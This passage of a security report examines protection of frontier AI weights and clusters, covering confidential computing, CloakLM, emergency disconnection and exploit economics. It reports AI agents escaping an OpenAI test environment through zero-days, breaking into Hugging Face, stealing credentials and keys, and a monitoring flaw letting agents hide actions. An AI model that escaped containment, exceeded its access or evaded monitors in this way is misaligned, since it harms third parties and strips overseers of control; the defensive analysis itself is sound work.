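The SL5 draft says the accelerator should protect itself without relying on the host. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators don't fully do this, because they depend on a protected environment in the host's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. An attacker who breaks the processor's protection can therefore undermine the accelerator's too. The draft cites Ascend-CC, a research design that doesn't require trusting the main processor. Operators can't add this feature to chips they have already bought, because chip makers have to include it before they finalise a chip for manufacturing.

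Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats these products are meant to withstand. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that confidential computing encrypts data on its way to the accelerator and controls who can read the accelerator's memory, but leaves the weights in that memory unencrypted. Encrypting them there would slow every calculation too much. Someone who can probe the chip directly might therefore still read them.

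Researchers have broken the processors' protected environments several times:

- In 2018 the Foreshadow attack extracted Intel attestation keys using software alone. With such a key, an attacker could pretend that an unprotected machine was a protected one. Intel fixed the flaw with updates.
- In December 2024 the BadRAM researchers used about $10 of equipment to make a memory module lie about its size. This let them get around AMD's protection and fake attestation results. AMD released a firmware fix.
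- In October 2025 the TEE.fail researchers placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems and showed that they could use them to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing too. The manufacturers consider this kind of physical attack out of scope.

TEE.fail is of little use to a remote attacker with a hypervisor zero-day unless they have an accomplice in the data centre. Confidential computing is therefore well worth having against remote attackers, even with these breaks. It is much weaker when the attacker is a state that can bribe a technician, or when a company rents machines in a building it doesn't control.

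Confidential computing also covers only part of a large cluster. Jain and colleagues write that the protected zone is currently limited to one group of directly linked accelerators, and that the largest such group fills one rack. A larger job loses this protection if even one of its machines is unprotected. They cite slowdowns of roughly 10–20% and say that most companies run their models without confidential computing.

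Gekker and colleagues propose replacing this arrangement with a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the computation on them. It would have no operating system or hypervisor to exploit and would accept only a few commands. They think it is several years from production. Leading firms told researchers that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop. The module would mainly run finished models, so training would still need weight enclaves or something like them.

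### CloakLM

CloakLM is a cheaper measure for companies that run finished models on rented hardware. It targets attackers who can copy the raw contents of an accelerator's memory, or watch the data on its way there, without controlling the host. These attackers see only unlabeled numbers, but standard software stores each layer in one continuous block and loads the layers in order, which makes it fairly easy to work out where the numbers belong.

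CloakLM removes these clues in three ways. It loads the layers in random order. It scatters each layer across the accelerator's memory in 2-megabyte pages, which it can rearrange from time to time. It also fills the connection between host and accelerator with harmless traffic, which slows anyone copying memory through it.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. In about eight hours, they reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model from copied memory, but couldn't reconstruct even 64 megabytes of a protected one. CloakLM also increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes of memory from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. Scattering the pages took a few seconds and didn't measurably slow the model's answers. In another test, they simulated an attacker watching the connection to steal a small image classifier. CloakLM reduced the stolen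 copy's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing between the two possible answers.

These attacks were designed for systems with no defence, so the results probably overstate how well CloakLM protects against an attacker who knows about it. The pages are out of order but still readable, so an attacker with an earlier version of the model might be able to match many of them to that version by their contents.

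CloakLM also assumes that nobody has compromised the host, which has the information needed to put the pages back in order. It would add almost no protection against Januscape, PwnEscape or a stolen vCenter login. It supplements confidential computing for companies that worry about the hardware around their machines. Jain and colleagues leave training for later work.

### What an outbound limit leaves exposed

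An attacker can sabotage a model without sending anything out. Someone who gets control of a program in an enclave could delete checkpoints or alter weights, however low the limit on outgoing data. An attacker could also poison the training data, because even a disconnected network needs data from outside. The draft tells operators to hold incoming data in a separate area and screen it, but says the best available methods aren't good enough against sophisticated attackers.

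Limiting bandwidth does little to protect small secrets. At 1 megabit per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send. If an attacker has already stolen an encrypted checkpoint from a backup outside the enclave, sending out its key lets them decrypt the model. Encrypted copies outside the enclave therefore weaken its protection, unless the keys stay in hardware that never releases them.

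Research ideas are almost as easy to steal. Ten pages of text describing a new training method take a quarter of a second to send, and a gigabyte of source code takes a little over two hours. The draft counts research and software among the assets to protect, but relies on the disconnected network and staff vetting to do so. RAND (2026) has since extended its framework for protecting weights to algorithmic research. To a competitor with plenty of accelerators, the ideas could be worth nearly as much as one finished model.

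A thief can also use the model's genuine answers to train an imitation, a technique called distillation. One day's output at 1 megabit per second is about 2.7 billion tokens. Checking that answers come from the model doesn't prevent this, because the answers are genuine. Gekker and colleagues say that even a secure weight module wouldn't solve it. But the imitation is usually worse than the original, and the thief must first get the answers off the disconnected network.

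### The cost to distributed training

Each weight enclave has to be in a single facility, and the draft doesn't allow direct network connections between enclaves. This is a serious problem for a company that wants to train one model across several data centres, because the sites normally exchange updates after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits, an update can be as large as the weights, so one exchange could take 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

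Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be impossible under their rules. Their one suggestion, which they call speculative, is for sites to exchange updates once a day on encrypted drives during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Each site could work through many attempts on its own between exchanges. But if a step takes ten seconds, a site would complete 8,640 steps between exchanges. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023 to reduce communication between sites, typically exchanges updates about every 500 steps, which is about 17 times as often.

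The limit doesn't slow training within one enclave, because the accelerators there can exchange data at full speed. A company can therefore avoid the problem by building one very large site, if it can get enough land and electricity for it. It may also be able to keep the largest training runs outside the SL5 network and move only the finished model in, but then the late checkpoints, which are nearly as valuable as the finished model, have weaker protection.

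The rule might change, because Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether long-distance links can be made safe against the most capable states, even with two or more encryption devices in series. They ask for evidence on this and for other ways to train across sites. Until they have an answer, a company that follows the draft should plan each large training run for a single building or campus, years before it needs the space.

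## Disconnecting systems or stopping work until a fix exists

The isolation in the SL5 draft is permanent and takes years to build. An operator without that isolation can still disconnect a system within hours of learning that attackers can get through it. When a boundary such as a login gateway or a hypervisor has failed and nobody can repair it yet, the remaining options are to disconnect the faulty component, stop the job behind it, or move the weights somewhere the attacker can't reach.

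### The Ivanti gateways

The best-documented official precedent dates from early 2024, when attackers were exploiting two flaws that Ivanti had not yet patched in Connect Secure and Policy Secure, its products for controlling access to an organisation's internal network. On 19 January, CISA (2024) ordered civilian federal agencies to apply mitigations, remove any compromised gateways, and install updates within 48 hours of their release.

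Duo's *CISA federal agencies must disconnect vulnerable Ivanti appliances* reports that Ivanti delayed its patches and then found a third flaw that attackers were already using. After federal agencies had relied on mitigation alone for 12 days, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* of 31 January gave them until 11:59 p.m. on Friday 2 February to disconnect every affected Ivanti gateway.

CISA said some attackers had worked around the earlier mitigations and detection methods. It also knew of intruders who had left so few traces that an integrity checker, which looks for altered files, was of limited use. Agencies could therefore no longer rely on the mitigations or on a clean result from the checker.

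Ivanti released its first patches that same day, though only for some versions, according to SC Magazine's *Federal agencies have until Feb 3 to disconnect Ivanti VPNs*. Agencies that could already patch still had to disconnect first. To reconnect a gateway, they had to reset it to factory settings, rebuild it with a supported version, and replace any certificates, keys and passwords it might have exposed. CISA also told them to assume that attackers had compromised the associated domain accounts, and to reset the passwords for those accounts twice by 1 March. Ivanti replaced its first patches with new updates on 8 February (CISA, 2024), so agencies that had rebuilt their gateways promptly had to update them again.

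Disconnecting a gateway disrupts much less work than stopping a cluster, because the computers behind the gateway can keep running and only remote staff lose access. The operator in the vCenter case could have disconnected its BeyondTrust appliance with similarly little disruption.

CISA also has a broader standing rule for flaws in its catalogue, which is to stop using a product that has no mitigation. CISA (2026) updated the directive behind the catalogue in June 2026 but kept this instruction, which appears, for example, in a newer entry copied in cyber.trackr.live's *Broadcom VMware vCenter Path Traversal Vulnerability*. Agencies now have three days to deal with the most dangerous flaws. The law firm Wiley's *CISA directive highlights risk based vulnerability management* points out that such a deadline is based on the assumption that a patch or mitigation already exists.

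The rule's weakness is that it depends on whether a mitigation exists, not whether it works. Ivanti's customers had a mitigation in January 2024, so the rule alone would have left their gateways running, and CISA had to issue a separate order. An AI company that adopts the rule should also disconnect systems when there is good evidence that attackers are getting past the mitigation.

### OpenAI's decisions in June and July 2026

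In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to decide between mitigating and stopping in its own research cluster. It was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents under evaluation (models that work through a task with software tools) got out of their test environment through unknown flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes no theft of weights, but it gives dates for nearly every defensive decision:

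| Date in 2026 | Event or decision |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects scanning inside the research network. Staff trace it to an evaluation and let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that an intruder has administrator control of the package server. They take it offline, preserve its storage and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI builds a new server, removes a shared credential from new jobs and blocks the vulnerable paths |
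| 6 July | OpenAI reports the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain outside access through a different unknown flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | A new alert arrives, and OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. It initially denies all outbound traffic from research jobs, blocks their access to the package server and later removes the server |
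| By 23 July | OpenAI shuts down the jobs that use the main model's family and locks down the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the main model and of models derived from it |

The decision of 27 June looks worst in hindsight. Staff already knew that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, and another team had seen agents get onto the internet about a month earlier. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Other jobs used the same server, so stopping that one evaluation would not have been enough, but it would have caused very little disruption because the evaluation could have been run again later.

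The measures of 5 and 6 July were sensible temporary mitigations for the flaw OpenAI knew about. The new server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours later. A patch for the reported flaw would not have prevented this, because the agents were now using a different flaw. By 29 July, JFrog had released fixes for nine flaws in the product (Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*).

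Any plan to disconnect a system "until a fix exists" assumes that the known flaw is the only serious one, which was wrong for JFrog's server and for Ivanti's gateways. If a serious flaw has just been found in a component and somebody is actively looking for more, it is safer to ask whether the cluster needs the component at all. OpenAI could have kept the package server offline after 5 July, but some evaluations would have had to wait or run without new packages.

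OpenAI then moved the model family's weight checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing their encryption keys. Even so, it found another checkpoint from the family still in use and shut it down on 29 July, six days after the others. To be sure it has stopped a model, an operator needs an up-to-date list of copies before an emergency.

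OpenAI has also changed how staff decide whether to stop work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The new rule makes pausing the default after a serious alert, whereas on 27 June staff would have needed a reason to stop the evaluation.

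An hour would still be too slow against a thief with a 10-gigabit connection, who can copy 2 terabytes of weights in less than half an hour. At 100 megabits per second, the same thief would have copied only about 2% of the weights after an hour. A rule for stopping quickly works much better on a cluster that already limits outgoing data.

### Zero-days or poor segregation

Much of the public criticism was about OpenAI's network rather than the server's flaws. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained in September that nearly all his posts drew five to ten comments criticizing the company's sandboxes or telling it to just disconnect its models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). He thought the comments showed how little the public understood about training. Training jobs need many different tools and resources,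 and thousands of researchers build and change the environments they run in.

The critics focus on segregation, which means dividing a network so that untrusted code can't reach anything with an outside connection. OpenAI's own account largely supports them. The evaluation jobs had no direct internet access, but they could reach a server that did. Many jobs also shared one credential for that server, and the agents could leave each other messages there without exploiting any flaw. If OpenAI had filled the server with approved packages in advance and then cut its outside connection, an agent that took it over would have had no route from it to the internet.

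Two later incidents also happened without a zero-day. On 19 July, agents took over a host through a Linux kernel flaw that was already public. On 20 September, a model got out of a supposedly offline training environment because of a configuration error.

Still, the unknown flaws mattered. On 9 July OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, and it got out only by exploiting the package server. The segregation might have held if the server had no flaw, though better segregation would also have greatly limited what the agent could do with the flaw. The critics' explanation is more useful to operators because they can remove a route to the internet without knowing which flaw somebody will find next.

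The engineer explained why the route existed but didn't show that it was necessary. OpenAI later removed live internet access from its frontier training.

### The rebuilt training environment

On 23 October OpenAI said in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that its frontier models no longer have live internet access during training. They use what the company calls an offline world, a stored copy of part of the web where they can practise browsing, searching and using applications, according to the company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents can still use browsers and coding tools, but only inside this closed environment, and can communicate only with authorised agents.

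Some services are harder to disconnect. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July, OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Without them, staff would struggle to see what the cluster was doing or control who logged in. When OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the environment, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors, including weaknesses in almost all of these services. OpenAI says it responded with patches and tighter network restrictions, and reported the flaws to the vendors.

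The technical report on the July incident describes layers of protection that are meant to be independent. Untrusted model code must run inside a virtual machine. The surrounding sandbox restricts which addresses the code can reach, and the cluster's infrastructure applies separate restrictions, so an agent that escapes its virtual machine may get past the sandbox's rules but still face the cluster's. OpenAI also added controls to stop a compromised job or service from changing its own network boundary, after agents with stolen credentials set up internet-facing connections in its cloud in July.

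Two layers are independent only if one failure can't disable both. A single administrator account with rights over both the sandbox and the cluster firewall would undo most of the benefit of having two layers, and so would a software flaw that both share. The SL5 draft is stricter and calls for two encryption devices from different manufacturers.

OpenAI designed the environment mainly to contain its own models, but it should also hinder an outside attacker who takes over a training machine and tries to send the weights out. OpenAI's controls include detecting unusual volumes of outgoing data. This is useful but weaker than the limit in the SL5 draft, because it raises an alert and doesn't physically cap the flow.

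### Deciding when to restart

After the September escape, OpenAI paused frontier training for 11 days, resuming on 1 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it first tested the environment, made the necessary fixes and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI decides whether training can proceed using safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk is acceptable, and these now cover large-scale attacks by its own agents.

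According to The Tribune, OpenAI says these attacks revealed no way onto the internet that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. This is a much weaker claim than finding no route at all, because the attacks could still have found a route that sets off an alarm or a silent one that is hard to use. Some standard of this kind is unavoidable, since nobody can prove that a system has no flaws left, but this one relies heavily on the monitors.

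There is some reason to doubt them. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found a flaw agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but as of October they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI also hasn't said what would justify giving the models live internet access again.

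The failed restart of 7 July is more instructive. By then OpenAI had done several of the things CISA required of Ivanti's customers: it had rebuilt the server, revoked credentials and blocked the known flaw. Its account mentions no attempt to break into the new server by another route before the evaluations resumed. Taken together, the Ivanti and OpenAI cases suggest that an operator should restart only when:

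1. The fixed version is running on every affected machine, or the component is gone.
2. Staff have rebuilt the machines that the intruder could have changed.
3. Staff have replaced the credentials and signing keys that the intruder could have copied. On 19 July agents regained control of OpenAI's package server with a signing key that other agents had stolen six days earlier.
4. Someone has tried to break in by new routes and has not merely repeated the old attack.
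5. Staff can stop the job within minutes, and everyone knows who has the authority to do it.

The fourth condition is the hardest to define, because a failed attack may only mean that the attackers were not good enough. The operator should decide in advance how much effort the test needs. If managers decide after the accelerators have been idle for a week, they will be tempted to accept whatever testing has been done.

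Work can resume in stages. Help Net Security reports that in August OpenAI cleared its research jobs one by one and prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the secured environments. A significant number of other jobs stayed paused. Resuming in stages gets part of the cluster working again and limits the damage if the new environment has another vulnerability.

### What stopping costs

At $3 per accelerator-hour, leaving the illustrative 4,000-accelerator job idle costs $288,000 a day, or about $3.2 million for 11 days. Idling 100,000 accelerators for 11 days would cost about $79 million. These are upper limits, because the operator can often use the machines for something else. OpenAI's two-week pause in August covered only part of its training. Its largest planned runs stayed on hold for longer while smaller ones continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training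 for two weeks* (2026).

Lost research time may well matter more to a company than idle machines. OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely theft is and how much the model is worth.

Safer operation after a restart also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. If all 4,000 accelerators were running monitored inference, the operator would need another 800, at about $58,000 a day. After 55 days, this added cost would exceed the cost of the 11-day stop.

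Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that full disconnection was practical. According to InfoCom, he argued that separating AI data centres from the internet would essentially mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also questioned whether the security benefits would justify this burden for a company acting alone.

Adler's objection is strong against permanent separation, which is roughly what the SL5 draft proposes. It is much weaker against separation during a two-week emergency, when a small team on site could keep an existing job running. It also doesn't apply to every measure short of full separation, since OpenAI has cut its models off from the live internet without announcing that its researchers will move to the data centres. Anthropic had already started restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

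The cost also depends on what the operator disconnects. Often the job can continue:

| Component with the unfixed flaw | What to disconnect | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-access gateway | The gateway | Training, with staff on site or using another way in |
| Management console | The console | Training, but nobody can create or migrate guests |
| Package server | The server | Jobs that already have their software |
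| Shared storage | The storage system | Training until the next failure, preferably with checkpoints saved on the hosts' own disks |
| Hypervisor | Untrusted guests on the same hosts | Training, if the job's own guests are trustworthy |

The last row is the least secure. If the operator suspects that an intruder is already on the hosts, removing the other guests doesn't help, and the training job has to stop too.

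A long training run on a fixed collection of text can usually continue without the internet, because the data is already on site. Reinforcement learning with web tools is harder to disconnect, and OpenAI had to build its copy of the web to keep such training going. An operator that prepares such copies in advance can disconnect in an emergency with much less disruption.

### What stopping can't undo

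Disconnecting a system stops further copying but can't retrieve data that has already left. OpenAI denied all outbound traffic on 20 July, a week after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already reported that the intruders accessed internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

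Stolen credentials also keep working after the operator stops the job that leaked them, so the operator has to replace every one. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from a service where OpenAI stored passwords and keys. If an attacker has copied the weights, the operator can't revoke them, and stopping the training run protects only later checkpoints.

Stopping a job doesn't protect its checkpoints. They remain on the storage system, where an attacker who exploits a flaw in that system can still read them. The operator therefore has to disconnect the storage too, or take the model itself offline.

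Switching a machine off erases its memory, which may hold the only evidence of what the intruder did, so operators should usually leave the machine running and cut its network connection. They should do this at the switches or by pulling cables, where an intruder on the management console cannot interfere. They should also cut all the suspected routes at nearly the same time, because an intruder who notices the first cut may use the remaining connections to send out whatever data is ready or to delete the checkpoints.

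## Whether temporary mitigations last until the fix arrives

Disconnecting a cluster for every new flaw is impractical for most operators, so they rely on a temporary measure until they can install the fix. The measure blocks only one flaw, and an attacker may find another. Developers may also publish a fix for a flaw before anyone has warned operators about it, and attackers can study the new code and exploit the flaw before operators have the fixed version.

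### The dispute over sparse and dense flaws

How much blocking one flaw helps depends partly on how many others an attacker could find. In May 2014 the security researcher Bruce Schneier asked in *The Atlantic* whether software flaws were sparse or dense. Dan Geer, who worked for the US intelligence community's investment fund, took up the question at the Black Hat conference that August. Removing one serious flaw helps noticeably if a program has six, but makes no detectable difference if it has six thousand. Geer proposed that the US government offer ten times the going price for zero-days and publish everything it bought. That plan makes sense only if flaws are sparse enough to run out.

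RAND's 2017 study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, supplied some of the first good data by examining more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group of exploit developers. The median life was five years; a quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the group's flaws per year. The same year, Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated that 15–20% of flaws are rediscovered each year, based on about 4,300 flaws in widely studied software such as browsers and Android.

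Low rediscovery helps an operator waiting for a fix, because nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. It also suggests that many other flaws remain, since two groups searching for a small number of flaws would keep finding the same ones. Both studies describe a time when people did nearly all the searching. RAND's exploit developers typically took 22 days to write a working exploit for a flaw they had already found.

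### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In mid-October 2026 OpenAI had an unreleased model search the latest Linux kernel for flaws that turn an ordinary user account into root, the account with full control of a machine. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* describes the steps:

1. One group of agents picked out the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the kernel.
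2. A second group searched that code for 12 hours and reported 2,308 candidate flaws.
3. Other agents tried to trigger each candidate in an isolated virtual machine. They reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours.
4. Exploit-writing agents attacked machines running a common desktop system with its standard protections switched on. They produced 1,169 working root exploits, which came from 948 distinct flaws.

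Using the model cost $1,213,430, or about $1,279 per distinct flaw, excluding the salaries of the people who built the system and checked its output. The per-flaw figure is an average over a very large batch, so an attacker who wanted just one exploit might pay more or less. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber had developed 24 such exploits. The figures are OpenAI's own, and TechRadar thought the announcement read a little like marketing.

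OpenAI also tried the system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, Google's competition for attacking a hardened kernel that exposes fewer features. The system built 21 root exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. The hardening raised the cost per exploit by less than a quarter. A larger search of the hardened kernel might have become more expensive as the easy flaws ran out.

These results look much closer to Geer's case of six thousand flaws than to his case of six. An operator who blocks one of the 948 removes about 0.1% of the list.

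An accident in an early run is more relevant to temporary mitigations. The agents claimed 200 root exploits, each supposedly using a flaw that OpenAI had assigned. People checked and found that 20 had reached root through a different zero-day. OpenAI then tightened the rules and added an independent check.

The assigned flaws were still there and the agents were supposed to use them, so the 10% figure doesn't measure the chance of getting around a mitigation. If OpenAI had blocked those flaws and told the agents to find another way, the success rate could well have been higher. That experiment would be easy to run, and it would tell operators how much more time and money an attacker needs after the first flaw is blocked.

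### Root access and VM escape

All 948 exploits take an intruder from an account on a machine to root on the same machine, so none of them is a VM escape. In a virtualised cluster, an intruder who used one inside a guest would gain root on that guest but would still need another flaw to reach the host. The October run doesn't show how many VM escapes a similar search would find. Researchers found PwnEscape in three days, which suggests that VM escapes aren't extremely rare, but one success isn't enough to estimate how common they are.

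On bare metal, one of these exploits alone can take over the host. But containers often block some of the functions an exploit needs, and a training host can leave out features that a desktop system includes. Some root flaws still work from inside containers. The Record's *dirty frag linux kernel hit by second major bug* reports that two Linux flaws, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, both allowed container escape and affected nearly all distributions.

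Dirty Frag became public soon after Copy Fail and exploited the same underlying design weakness. Theori, which found Copy Fail with help from its own AI tools, had already said that its scans had found more flaws in the same area. An operator whose mitigation detected only the Copy Fail exploit would soon have needed another. Disabling the affected kernel feature, where jobs could run without it, was more likely to cover the later flaws too.

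In earlier years, outside researchers successfully attacked Mozilla's Firefox browser by altering shared template objects in its most privileged process. Mozilla then made those objects unchangeable by default. When its engineers later had an AI model try the same technique repeatedly, the change blocked every attempt, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026). The same scans still found 271 other security bugs, so the change didn't make the browser safe, but Mozilla no longer had to separately find and block each flaw that allowed this technique.

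This is a reason for operators to switch off a feature rather than filter one exploit, even when switching it off is more disruptive. Disabling nested virtualisation, for example, would also block attacks on any other flaw in the code that only nested guests reach.

### Whether defenders can run out of flaws to fix

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers have benefited from flaws that automated tools missed but patient people could find. If AI makes all flaws easy to find, it argues, defenders can find the same ones and fix them for everyone, which shrinks the attackers' advantage. This approach resembles Geer's plan, except that defenders search for flaws instead of buying them, and it also depends on flaws running out.

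We can't yet settle the matter from the number of Firefox fixes. *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 31 security bugs in April 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Firefox 159, released in October, still had 167 security patches (Arghire, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The drop from 423 to 167 is hard to interpret because the first figure covers a month and the second a single release. Mozilla has also changed its counting by publishing a separate advisory for each memory bug it finds internally, where it used to group them (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). Newer models may also find bugs that older ones missed, so the count could rise even as the code improves.

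A better measurement would have two teams search the same code independently and compare their lists. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The estimated total is

N = a × b / m

where a and b are the numbers of flaws the two teams find, and m is the number on both lists. Suppose a second team searched OpenAI's version of the kernel and found 900 flaws. If 450 of them were also among OpenAI's 948, the kernel would have about 1,900 such flaws, and fixing everything on both lists would remove nearly three quarters of them. If only 45 were on both lists, the total would be about 19,000, and fixing both lists would remove less than a tenth.

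Two teams with similar models would probably find the same easy flaws, which would make the estimate too low. The teams should therefore use models from different developers. For an AI cluster, the most useful code to search would be the part of the hypervisor that guests can reach.

### Adding up the layers

Even if flaws are dense, an attacker who needs to get through several barriers needs a working exploit for each one. OpenAI recommends layered defences for this reason, including isolation tools such as Firecracker and gVisor. If three layers each fail against an attacker with probability 10%, and the failures are independent, all three fail with probability

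0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that the attacker has one flaw that gets through all three. The chance of a complete failure becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1%.

The shared flaw makes a complete failure about 21 times as likely. These probabilities are invented, but they show where an operator's effort has the most effect:

| Design | Chance that the attacker gets through |
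|---|---|
| Three independent layers, each failing 10% of the time | 0.1% |
| The same layers, with a 2% chance of a shared flaw | 2.1% |
| Each layer's own failure rate cut to 5% | 2.0% |
| Chance of a shared flaw cut to 1% instead | 1.1% |
| A fourth layer added instead, sharing nothing with the others and failing 10% of the time | 0.2% |

Once a shared flaw dominates the risk, halving each layer's own failure rate barely reduces that risk. Adding one barrier that has nothing in common with the rest reduces it much more. In many clusters the guest, the host and the storage servers all run Linux, and the same administrators can log in to all of them. A firewall from another maker, with separate administrators, comes closer to the last row of the table.

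The calculation also depends on the attacker having a fixed set of exploits. An attacker who can keep searching works on one layer at a time, so the costs add up instead of multiplying. If an exploit for each layer cost $2,000, three layers would cost $6,000 to break, which is trivial compared with the value of a frontier model. Layers still help because each one takes time to break and gives staff another chance to notice the intrusion, but much of that benefit is lost if nobody is watching between them.

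At OpenAI in July, agents got out through a second unknown flaw less than two days after staff had replaced the first vulnerable server. Blocking the first flaw delayed the agents, but for much less time than the vendor needed to fix the product.

### Epoch's patch-gap test

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tested whether a model could exploit Firefox by reading fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet delivered to users, a delay known as the patch gap. It used GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and gave it a Firefox release and access to the public code changes made after that release. The model had to work out which changes were security fixes and build an attack that could read a file on a user's computer when the user visited a web page.

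The open model GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October 2026, taking 12 to 48 hours each time. The Russian news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) puts the cost at about $1,000 per exploit.

The flaws revealed by the published fixes weren't enough to complete the attack. Firefox displays web pages in a confined process, and the attack had to break out of it to read the user's files. In every run, the model found and used a previously unpublished flaw to do this. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch reported it. Repeating the test on Firefox 159 would show how much the result depended on that zero-day.

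Breaking through both of Firefox's layers cost the attacker about $1,000, so having more than one barrier isn't much protection in itself. But Chrome withstood a similar attack on which Epoch spent about $100,000. This is evidence that a capable model can't break every product cheaply, though it doesn't prove that Chrome is secure.

Anthropic's tests of the smaller version of GLM 5.3 had a different result for Chrome. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model combined a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known one and built an exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. This task was easier than Epoch's because the model started with public information about both flaws, but the result shows how little protection remains on an unpatched machine after disclosure.

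### From browsers to hypervisors

Part of the Firefox result probably carries over to AI infrastructure. Linux developers also publish fixes before most operators can install them, and an attacker who controls a guest virtual machine on a host can run any code inside it, much as a malicious web page can run code in a browser. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* gives some evidence from outside browsers (an N-day is a flaw with a published fix that some users haven't installed). From 21 Windows kernel patches, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model built 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control, compared with 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches.

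The Windows success rate was 38%, compared with 44% for Firefox, even though the model had no Windows source code. Operators of closed products such as ESXi and vCenter therefore can't assume that attackers will struggle to learn from a patch. However, attackers usually can't see a closed product's patch before customers can install it.

The Windows attacks don't cross from a guest virtual machine (VM) to its host. A VM escape may be harder to make reliable, because a failed attempt can crash the host and alert its operator. Results from browsers and desktop kernels can't show how long a model would need to turn a hypervisor fix into a working escape.

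Servers have a longer patch gap than browsers, though. GLM 5.3 needed at most two days, whereas OVHcloud finished its reboots for Januscape a month after the fix entered the public Linux source. For the first 17 days there was no public warning, so operators had no reason to disable nested virtualisation. An attacker reading every change to KVM might have noticed the fix and had weeks to use it.

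Mozilla has changed its practice in response to results of this kind. Braun and Kerschbaumer write that Firefox has had a faster release cycle since September. Thomas's *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* describes a further plan from 29 October. Mozilla will try not to have fixes for two layers of defence visible at the same time before users receive them, so that an attacker who learns of a flaw in one layer has fewer clues about the next. Mozilla also keeps some of its tests private until users have the fix, because a test can reveal how to trigger a flaw.

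Staggering the fixes adds risk, since Mozilla may have to hold one back while the other goes out, and someone else could find the unpatched flaw in the meantime. It would also have only partly addressed Epoch's attack, in which the second flaw was a zero-day with no published fix.

### The PHP embargo

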